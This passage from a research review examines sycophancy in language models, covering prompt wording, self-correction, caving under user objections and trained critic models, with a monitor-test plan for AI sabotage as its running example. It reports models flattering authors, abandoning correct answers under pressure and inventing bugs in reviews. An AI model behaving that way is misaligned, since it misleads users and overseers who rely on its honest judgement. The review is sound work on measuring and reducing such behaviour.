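A relative loss of 34% would reduce an accuracy of 59% to about 39%. If the models had simply deferred to the user, accuracy would have fallen by about the same amount in all three conditions, because the user gave an opinion in each. The third kind of argument seems to have persuaded the models, and explicit reasoning did not clearly protect them against it.

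The third condition is harder to interpret because it also changed the wrong answers, which were now ones that a fairly strong model had actually reached. The other models may already have been prone to the same mistakes. Avena and colleagues also did not test how much a correct suggestion would have helped. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an AI has helped to write a plan, since its justification for the plan may be unusually convincing to an AI reviewer.

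### Presenting the plan as a stranger's

An obvious remedy is to leave out whose plan it is. Sharma's team found that assistants give more positive feedback when the user claims to have written a text. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect when personal accounts are presented as the user's own rather than a narrator's. In the paper's example, a model judging the narrator called the actions unethical and a breach of duty. When the same account came from the user, the model softened its verdict but still mentioned some procedural concerns. The paper also reports that emotionally vulnerable users are less likely to get honest feedback, so the researcher might get less criticism of her monitor test if her message mentions a stressful deadline.

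However, there is no agreed list of flaws in personal conduct, so a harsher verdict in that experiment isn't necessarily more accurate. Changing the author can also affect more than the model's tendency to please. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which uses models to simulate survey respondents, found that rewriting questions in the third person shifted the answers. It offers three explanations, which its experiment does not separate. The model may behave less as if someone were evaluating it, it may no longer have a user's opinion to agree with, or it may have switched from answering as a person to predicting what people would answer.

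It would be a mistake for a researcher to present her own plan as a rival's, because this may only replace the model's bias toward approval with a bias toward rejection. In Sharma's experiment, feedback became more negative when the user claimed to dislike a text. The wording "Someone sent me this plan" gives the model less indication of the user's opinion.

### Telling a model not to agree

Many users try a more direct approach and tell the assistant not to flatter them. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this with a measure that needs no correct answers. They asked a model the same question twice, once with a hint that the answer was yes and once with a hint that it was no. The hints contained no evidence. The score is

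S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers after a hint of yes ÷ share of "yes" answers after a hint of no)

The calculation adds a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means the hints made no difference. At 0.3, the model says yes about twice as often when the user hints at yes, and at 1, ten times as often. A negative score means the hints push the model toward the opposite answer.

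Bhalla and Gligorić gave six models 500 items from each of three collections: Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and contested debate questions. The hints ranged from tentative to certain and were phrased as statements, questions or commands to consider something. On the Reddit posts, a hint made the least affected model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 1.3 times as likely on average to give the suggested verdict (a score of 0.13), and the most affected, Mistral Large 3, about 3.3 times as likely (0.52). Commands that expressed certainty tended to have the largest effect and questions the smallest, so "is this plan sound?" is probably a safer opening than "consider that this plan is certainly sound".

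The researchers then tried two remedies on the debate questions. The first was an instruction that included "Do not be sycophantic" and told the model not to let the user's premise affect its answer. It moderately reduced sycophancy in some models but was unreliable. Llama 4 Scout followed the hints more than before, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users on these questions, did so even more. The instruction also helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

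The second remedy had the model reason from the opposite assumption. After ten worked examples, the model went through five steps:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting and give a first answer.
2. Work out what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide which side general knowledge favours.
4. Answer as if the user had suggested nothing.
5. Give a final answer after considering both possibilities.

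The method brought the score close to zero in most models. At medium certainty, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07, so a hint that had made a "yes" about nine times as likely now made it 1.2 times as likely. The examples all came from debate questions, but the method also reduced the effect of hints on most models in the other two collections.

Some models over-corrected. Haiku's score at high certainty was −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often when the user hinted at yes as when they hinted at no. Gemma 3 4B still favored the user's hint at the same certainty level, with a score of 0.37. In a further test, Sonnet still changed its answers when the researchers supplied real evidence for or against a claim, so it had not simply learned to ignore everything in the message.

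The comparison between the remedies isn't entirely fair. The first required a one-word answer, while the second gave the model the same instruction against sycophancy plus ten examples and room to reason. Some of the improvement may come from that room, whatever the model reasons about. More importantly, a score of zero only means that the user's hint has no effect. A reviewer that always approved plans, or always rejected them, would also score zero. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that their models still gave a reasonable mix of answers, but contested debate questions can't show whether the models became more accurate or raised more false alarms.

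*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that resistance to pressure will carry over to reviews. It compares an assistant's default manner with three assigned personas. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, the "objective" persona finished with 82% accuracy, the default with 60% and the most sycophantic persona with 9%. But the default and the sycophantic personas became more positive about a piece of work at similarly high rates after the user said they liked it. A prompt that stops a model from abandoning facts may therefore do little to improve its feedback on a draft. The factual test also favors a model that never changes its answer, because the user was always wrong.

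None of these studies tests the request "be brutally honest." It resembles the instruction in *SWAY* but asks for harshness as well as independence, and a model can be harsh without finding anything new. I expect it would make a model flag problems more readily but do little to help it tell real flaws from sound work.

### Asking for a critic

Giving the model a role is another common remedy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) compared three framings using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model. The model received opposite opinions on the same topic in separate requests, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is following the user. On the topics where this happened, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a friend in casual conversation, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt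 cast it as an expert giving an honest assessment.

Almost all of the improvement came from dropping the friendly role, and the expert role added very little. With the neutral prompt, the model still agreed with factually correct statements 100% of the time, so it had not become contrary. The opinions tested were mostly matters of taste, though, and declining to rank cats and dogs is much easier than finding a flaw in a plan.

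In his main experiment, Buchan tried a cruder remedy called steering, which adds a pattern of internal activity that pushes the model towards disagreement. Agreement with sycophantic opinions collapsed, but agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%.

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared six wordings of a critic's instructions in a system where models discuss how to clean a data set. One wording asked for constructive criticism, another emphasised verification, and another included a checklist. On one error-detection benchmark, every wording improved F1 by 12 to 27 points. F1 penalises false alarms, so the gain can't come from flagging everything, although a better threshold for flagging errors could explain some of it.

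On tasks where the critic could not verify the answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one, however the researchers worded its role. For example, when the task was to fill in missing values, critics rejected correct values because they did not appear in the original data, even though missing values are absent from that data by definition. Finding a flaw in a research plan is closer to detection, but many flaws in safety plans are hard to verify, so it is unclear which result applies.

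A devil's advocate has to argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned this role struggled to argue for points they did not believe, and raised superficial or unpersuasive objections. Whether models have the same difficulty is largely untested. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) comes closest to testing this, but it steers the model towards a devil's-advocate persona instead of prompting it to adopt one. On eight true and eight false claims, the steered Qwen model gave the correct fact for seven of the true ones and six of the false ones, and its other three answers were unclear, so it evidently did not contradict everything. However, the test used only 16 claims, and the only grader was an AI that knew which answers came from the steered model.

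A better-documented drawback of asking explicitly for errors is that a model can also flag more code that has already been fixed. Shahriar's team compared a neutral request with a request to identify violations of secure coding guidelines. The second request raised the share of vulnerable functions flagged by an average of 16 percentage points. For Sonnet 4.6, that share rose from 73% to 92%, but the share of repaired functions flagged also rose, from 63% to 92%.

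Pressing a reviewer for more errors raises the share of false ones. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested this by requiring a reviewer to find new errors in a second round. Real errors found per piece of work rose from 2.64 to 3.03, while false ones rose from 5.23 to 8.47. About one in three of the original findings was real, but only about one in nine of the additional ones. Reviewers who have already found the easy errors seem to invent others when the request implies that more exist.

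Asking for a list of problems before a verdict may help because the model can't then choose the problems to fit a verdict it has already given. There is little evidence for this, and a list can also create false confidence. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao gave the model the tool's findings as a checklist. The number of pairs it judged correctly fell from 10 to 5 or 6, because it declared more functions safe once it had completed the list.

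### One plan with four requests

The researcher could send her monitor test to an assistant with any of the four requests below. The corrected copy is the same plan with an added instruction telling the agent to hide its sabotage. The effects are predictions based on the experiments above, and nobody has tested these particular requests.

| Request | Likely effect on the flawed plan | Likely effect on the corrected copy |
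|---|---|---|
| "I'm excited about this plan, and a colleague has confirmed that the sabotage is realistic. What do you think?" | A higher threshold, and less checking of the sabotage, which is where the flaw is | Few false alarms |
| "Be brutally honest about my plan." | More complaints in a harsher tone, which include the flaw only if the model notices it | More false alarms |
| "Someone sent me this plan. Is it sound?" | Less reason to spare the author, but no new reason to search | Little change |
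| "Suppose the test goes well and the monitor later fails. How could that happen, and does the plan rule it out? Then give a verdict." | A search for failures that the test would miss, including hidden sabotage | Some far-fetched failures, which the question about ruling them out should limit |

The fourth request borrows *SWAY*'s opposite assumption and applies it to the plan's outcome. It also tells the model roughly where to look, so a better result would not show that the model had withheld criticism under the other requests. This hardly matters to the researcher, who wants to find the flaw, but someone studying agreeableness would learn more from comparing the first and third requests.

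She should count a review as a success only if it points out that the agent never hides its sabotage. Otherwise a harsh review that rejects the plan over its sample size would score as well as one that found this problem.

Suppose an evaluator tries the last three requests on 50 flawed plans and 50 corrected copies, with these invented results.

| Request | Flaws named | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
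| "Someone sent me this plan" | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1.50 |
| "Be brutally honest" | 30 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.43 |
| "Suppose the monitor later fails" | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 2.00 |

The model finds the same number of flaws with the second and third requests, but only the third makes it better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. With 50 plans of each kind, even the difference between 1.43 and 2.00 could easily be chance. An evaluator would need several hundred of each to be reasonably sure the difference is real, and should choose the wording using one set of plans and test it on another.

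## Self-correction experiments

When a model reviews its own answer, it has no other author to please, so flattery is an unlikely reason for any mistakes it misses. The same weakness would still make it a poor critic of anyone's work. In other experiments, a user objects to the model's answer. A model that then drops a right answer may be deferring to the user, but it may also have been unsure already or have treated the objection as evidence.

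### Early results on self-review

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. They called this intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no new information or outside check. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

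When asked to review its answers to commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 often replaced right ones with wrong ones, perhaps because a request for a review implies that something needs changing. Earlier papers had reported that self-review helped, but in some of them the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose to 89.7%, so it could benefit from a second attempt as long as something else judged which answers needed one.

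*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, similarly found no convincing success on general tasks when a model was only prompted to write its own feedback. Self-correction worked when a reliable tool such as a code interpreter supplied the feedback, or when developers had fine-tuned the model for it on a large scale. It also worked on a few tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York. The bottleneck was producing good feedback, since models could usually revise well once they had it.

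The survey also found that some reported gains came from prompts that made the first answer worse. One well-known method put wrongly labeled examples in the prompt for the first attempt and gave proper instructions only for the revision.

### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

These studies could not distinguish a model that cannot detect its error from one that does not check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes them by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the model's own reply begins with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer and the model writes a new reply. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently has the knowledge to correct it.

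Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 0.645. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder solutions containing real model mistakes. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

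| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Flattery would produce the opposite pattern, because a flatterer would leave the user's errors alone. (The user in this test shows no attachment to the wrong answer, so the test says little about users who do.)

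Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word contains no information about where the mistake is or how to fix it. The models therefore had most of the ability they needed to correct the error, but did not habitually check their work. Nobody had asked them to, and a model usually stops after a finished answer, as the one in Tsui's example does after giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. The name "blind spot" is slightly misleading, and "complacency" would be closer, because a model that stops there has not looked for a mistake.

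The word "Wait" does hint that something is wrong, though. Because every answer in the three collections contained an error, the results cannot show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. Huang's experiments suggest it might do so quite often.

Tsui traces the missing habit of self-correction to training data by counting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets, at least half the examples contained none of these words and 95% contained at most one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the answers a model learns to imitate almost never show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. Assistant training may therefore weaken self-criticism for a reason unrelated to agreeing with users.

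To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76%. On the school mathematics problems, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. It became worse at correcting the same errors in the user's message (55.6%, down from 65.2%), so a small part of the reduction came from this loss of ability. Over 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit.

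Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test, and a few do slightly better when the error is in their own reply. Qwen3-14B allows the clearest comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off. When the error was in its own reply, its average accuracy was 11.7% with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off but "Wait" added. Reasoning seems to improve resistance to users less. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning versions of a model gave way to repeated pressure less than their ordinary counterparts, but by at most 21.6%.

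The 64.5% figure is also weak evidence of how many real mistakes a model could be prompted to fix, because Tsui planted the errors. To check this, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had left uncorrected and showed each model its own mistakes as part of a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. They might have seen some of the rest under another prompt, but many were probably beyond their ability. A missing habit therefore explains most of the failures on planted errors and perhaps a small part of the failures on natural ones, at least in models of this size. If an assistant never thought of hidden sabotage while helping to write the monitor test, "Wait" may not make it do so.

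### Reviewing in a fresh session

A user can present a model's own work to it as somebody else's by pasting it into a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that the model had generated, each containing five planted errors. Song compared four kinds of review by F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

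| Review | Problems reported per piece | Planted errors found, of 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with the work only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its advantage over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed both advantages. Song withdrew the second claim after finding that 92% of the problem descriptions in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, so nobody could confirm they had come from a model. A language difference complicates the remaining comparison, because the model reviewed in Korean in the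 original session and in English in the new one.

This is weak support for a popular piece of advice. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) give a better reason to follow it in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They found that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation makes it look like their own, but that merely telling a model it was the author has little effect.

A researcher who drafted her plan with an assistant should probably still move the text to a new session before asking for a review. This also removes her earlier messages, including any that showed how much she liked the plan, so if the review is tougher, she can't tell which change helped. Moving the text does not give her a reviewer with different blind spots. Song had new sessions of the model check a draft of the paper itself. One found 15 errors, and a later one found ten more in the references that the earlier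 session had missed, including invented author names.

### When a user objects to an answer

Models often change an answer when a user merely questions it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when asked only "are you sure?". Whether changing an answer is a failure depends on whether the original was right.

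*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regressive changes, in which a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, from progressive changes, in which it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Its much-quoted sycophancy rate of 58.19%, across ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, includes both kinds. Progressive changes made up 43.52% of all cases and regressive changes only about 14.7%, so roughly three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophantic ended with the right answer.

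The combined rate of changes does not distinguish a model that accepts whatever it has just been told from one that recognises a good argument, because both would make many changes. Counting progressive changes, where the challenger argues for the right answer, is still defensible, since a model that accepts whatever it is told would change its answers in both directions. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises *SycEval* for putting warranted and unwarranted changes under one label. It also points out that *SycEval* grades only correctness, so a model passes if it keeps its right answer while praising the user's bad argument. A review that names a flaw while telling the author how strong her plan is would also pass.

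How often a model caves can depend on small details of the challenge. *SycEval* reported that objections raised before the model answers cause more caving than objections raised afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, in the two mildest forms of objection, only the early version included the user's preferred answer. In their tests on small open models, naming an answer increased the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

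When an instruction about the format of the reply was moved from the objection to the original question, caving on the same 36 questions rose by 19 points in one model and fell by 8 in another. A ranking of models by how easily they cave may therefore depend on where the tester puts the formatting instruction.

Asking "are you sure?" is probably a safer way to get an honest second look at a review than asking "I think the design is fine, are you sure?", which gives the model an answer to adopt.

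### Deference and updating on evidence

In the published version of *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues report that simple objections produced the most progressive changes, while objections with an invented citation produced the most regressive ones. A model that treats the conversation as evidence would be more easily misled by a claim that looks well supported, whereas a citation should make little difference to a model that only defers to the user.

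Shapira and colleagues argue that factual caving is mostly reasonable updating on what others say, taken too far. They judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right, because a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can be correct. The four frontier models they tested adopted a user's mistake about as readily when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. Models followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

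The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so they still seem to give the user some extra weight. Updating therefore explains much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

The same paper warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it resist valid corrections. Prompts against sycophancy made the frontier models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). The researchers then identified the weights that mattered most when two small open models gave in to users, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. The models gave in less and kept nearly all their other abilities, but they also corrected fewer of their own wrong answers when a reliable source pointed to the right one.

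When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the original search. Rerunning the original search on new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

A plan can mislead the model reviewing it without appealing to the model's tact, as false assurances did in Liu and Gao's experiments. Training the model to ignore the researcher's feelings would not fix this, and training it to distrust everything in the message would make it worse at recognizing good evidence.

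### Short and full replies

A model needs room to write out its reasoning to judge whether an objection is valid. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, and varied how much the model could write before giving a final answer. The cave rate is the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it changed to right ones. A limit of 96 tokens allows roughly 70 words. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and ARC contains school science questions.

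| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
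| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With short replies, the objection slightly lowered the accuracy of all the Qwen models, though only Qwen3-8B's loss was larger than chance would explain. With full replies, it raised their accuracy. The longer limit did little to reduce caving, which increased in two rows. Nearly all the improvement came from corrections that the short limit had prevented. *SycEval*'s standard objection requires "a CONCISE response", so it may also prevent some corrections.

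The Qwen models' full-length corrections were right more often than random switching would explain. A model that dropped every wrong answer and chose at random among the other three options would be right a third of the time, and these models did better even though they kept some of their wrong answers.

But it is less clear that the objection caused the gain. Lee recorded each original answer before the model had written any reasoning, then allowed up to 1,024 tokens after the objection. The gain may have come from the chance to reason, and the models might have reached the same accuracy without an objection if they had been allowed to reason from the start. Kamoi and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier work, where poor first answers made revision look effective.

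Some of these reversals are hard to justify as a response to evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. An objection then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. Yet even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%. The objection alone could justify that only if users were much better judges than this example assumes, though the model's later reasoning may also have misled it.

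Tone is also a poor guide to whether a model changes its answer. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its full replies to MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Scoring its politeness would have made it look extremely sycophantic. A user who reads only the opening of a reply might also come away with a conclusion that the rest of the reply contradicts.

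Lee also found that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction may depend partly on how much the model can reason. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, changing its internal activity reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity which wrong answers it would correct. When replies were short, the same classifier helped predict which right answers the model would drop, beyond what the model's confidence predicted, but it added nothing when the model gave full replies.

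When models have little room to reply, a single general readiness to change the answer seems to drive both behaviours. With more room, the two seem to vary more independently, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a reviewer that holds firm against bad objections and gives way to good ones. These results may not carry over to a frontier model defending its review of a research plan, because they come from models of at most 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and the objection contained no argument.

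### When a challenge helps

Whether challenging every answer helps overall depends on how many of them were right to begin with. If a is the share of right answers, k the cave rate and c the correction rate, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy when its initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of 75%.

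| Right answers before the challenge, of 100 | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 95 | 9.5 | 1.5 | −8 |

The same model, equally ready to reconsider on both tests, looks self-correcting on the hard one and sycophantic on the easy one, where it has more correct answers to abandon. This also makes Huang's results less surprising. GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of the mathematics problems correctly. Abandoning 5% of those correct answers would have lowered its score by 4.8 points, while correcting every mistake would have raised it by only 4.5.

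The rule is arithmetic on two rates that can change with the questions, so it doesn't predict by itself whether a challenge will help. When challenged, Qwen3-4B gave up 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU but only 3.6% on ARC, so the challenge still raised its accuracy on ARC, even though 85.9% of its answers there were already right.

These experiments also challenge every answer, whereas people mostly challenge the ones they dislike. Suppose a model reviews 100 flawed plans and 100 sound ones, and objects to 60 of the flawed plans and 20 of the sound ones. The people who wrote the plans dispute every objection and accept every approval. At the same rates as before, the model withdraws 10% of its correct objections and 30% of its mistaken ones, leaving objections to 54 flawed plans and 14 sound ones. It still gives 140 correct verdicts out of 200, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the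 six additional flawed plans it now approves.

If researchers challenge only the approvals instead, the model reverses 30% of its 40 mistaken approvals and 10% of its 80 correct ones. It now objects to 72 flawed plans and 28 sound ones, so the challenges catch 12 more flawed plans but add eight false alarms. These rates come from questions with a fixed list of answers, whereas a model that reverses its approval of a plan still has to find the flaw. Even so, a researcher has more to gain from asking "are you sure?" after a favourable review than after a critical one.

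## Experiments in training models to criticise

Prompts and challenges affect a model's responses only within one conversation. Developers can also train a model to criticise. One of the best-known critic models also went through preference training, so the results of these experiments are evidence about whether preference training has to produce weak critics.

### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

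An early OpenAI experiment compared the flaws a model could recognise with the flaws it described. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

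To compare the two abilities, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question. They then either kept the answer that the model judged less likely to be flawed, or had the model criticise both and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. People decided which criticisms of summaries were valid and serious, and a program did so for puzzles with known answers. If the model's own judgement picks better answers than its critiques do, the model is detecting something that it leaves out of the critiques.

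This happened with summaries and a type of logic puzzle. On summaries, the gap was about the same size in larger and smaller models. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques picked the better answers.

Flattery probably didn't cause the gap on summaries, even though the gap looks like withheld criticism. The researchers had trained these models only to imitate human examples, including examples of critiques, and no user was hoping for approval. A model may detect that a summary is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. The researchers suggest that it could, for example, detect the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have flaws. So when an assistant privately rates a plan as doubtful but gives it a mild review, the reason could be tact, but it could also be that the assistant can't describe the problem.

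The critiques still helped people find flaws. People wrote some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and others looked for problems in them. These reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from the model, and 27% of the time without them. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not noticeably increase the share of invalid criticisms.

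### Rewarding critics for finding planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI used preference training to make a critic of computer code called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the process:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if he had found it in a review. He also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
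2. The model being trained writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor ranks these critiques together with his own description of the bug. He also rates whether each one found the bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints.
4. The researchers use the overall rankings to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.
5. When the finished critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one.

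CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who worked on ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist, and think the contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments.

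Critics that made more comments caught more bugs but also invented more. The search procedure in the last step lets the user choose a balance between the two by picking the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + b × number of comments

where b is a bonus for each comment. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With b at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With b at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

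Raising b is like lowering the threshold for flagging a problem, but CriticGPT's training also made it better at telling real problems from false ones. The researchers compared it with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of ordinary training, using naturally occurring bugs and no search procedure. CriticGPT found more of the real problems, and a larger share of its claims were true. It still invented far more bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did.

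CriticGPT is strong evidence that preference training does not necessarily make a model too agreeable to criticise. It started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT and went through the same kind of training, but its raters ranked critiques of code they knew was broken, so they could see which critiques had found the bug. In terms of the amplification formula, the raters favoured the correct verdict, and training strengthened that preference.

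Critics trained without the altered code, only on rankings of critiques of unaltered code, did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. Raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to, which probably made the reward model less accurate. Unaltered code also contains fewer serious bugs, so critics had less to practise on. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' knowledge, but it suggests that hiring people to rank reviews of research plans would not be enough if they couldn't tell which reviews had found the real flaw.

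### Rewards from answers that a program can check

Paying contractors to plant bugs is slow, and the contractors can only reward criticism they understand. Training with verifiable rewards avoids both problems when the answers are known, as in mathematics. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a critic that works with a second model, the actor. The actor answers a problem, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The actor's weights stay fixed while the critic learns.

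Rewarding the critic when the revised answer was right made it too cautious. It learned to leave right answers alone but did little to fix wrong ones. The researchers then tried giving 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 points for keeping a right answer right. This critic fixed more wrong answers, but it didn't learn to protect the right ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other. A shift in the critic's threshold for calling an answer wrong would produce this pattern, with little gain in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

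The researchers therefore trained the critic in two stages. In stage one, it earns 1 point if its verdict on the original answer is correct and nothing otherwise, whether or not its comments help the actor. In stage two, the reward is

R + 0.2 × V

where R is 1 if the revised answer is right, V is 1 if the verdict on the original answer was correct, and each is 0 otherwise. A further penalty discourages the critic from moving far from its stage-one behaviour. The critic thus learns to give useful comments without losing its ability to judge.

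The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both actor and critic. MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K contains school problems.

| Critic | Right final answers, MATH | Correct verdicts, MATH | Right final answers, GSM8K | Correct verdicts, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Critic trained on examples | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
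| Critic with a reward based only on revisions (CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Two-stage critic | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

The headline gain of 9.02 percentage points is an average over three sets of problems, and compares the two-stage critic with no critic. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, since an actor without a critic gets only one. But an actor with the critic trained on examples also gets two attempts, and the two-stage critic beats that critic by an average of 7.3 points.

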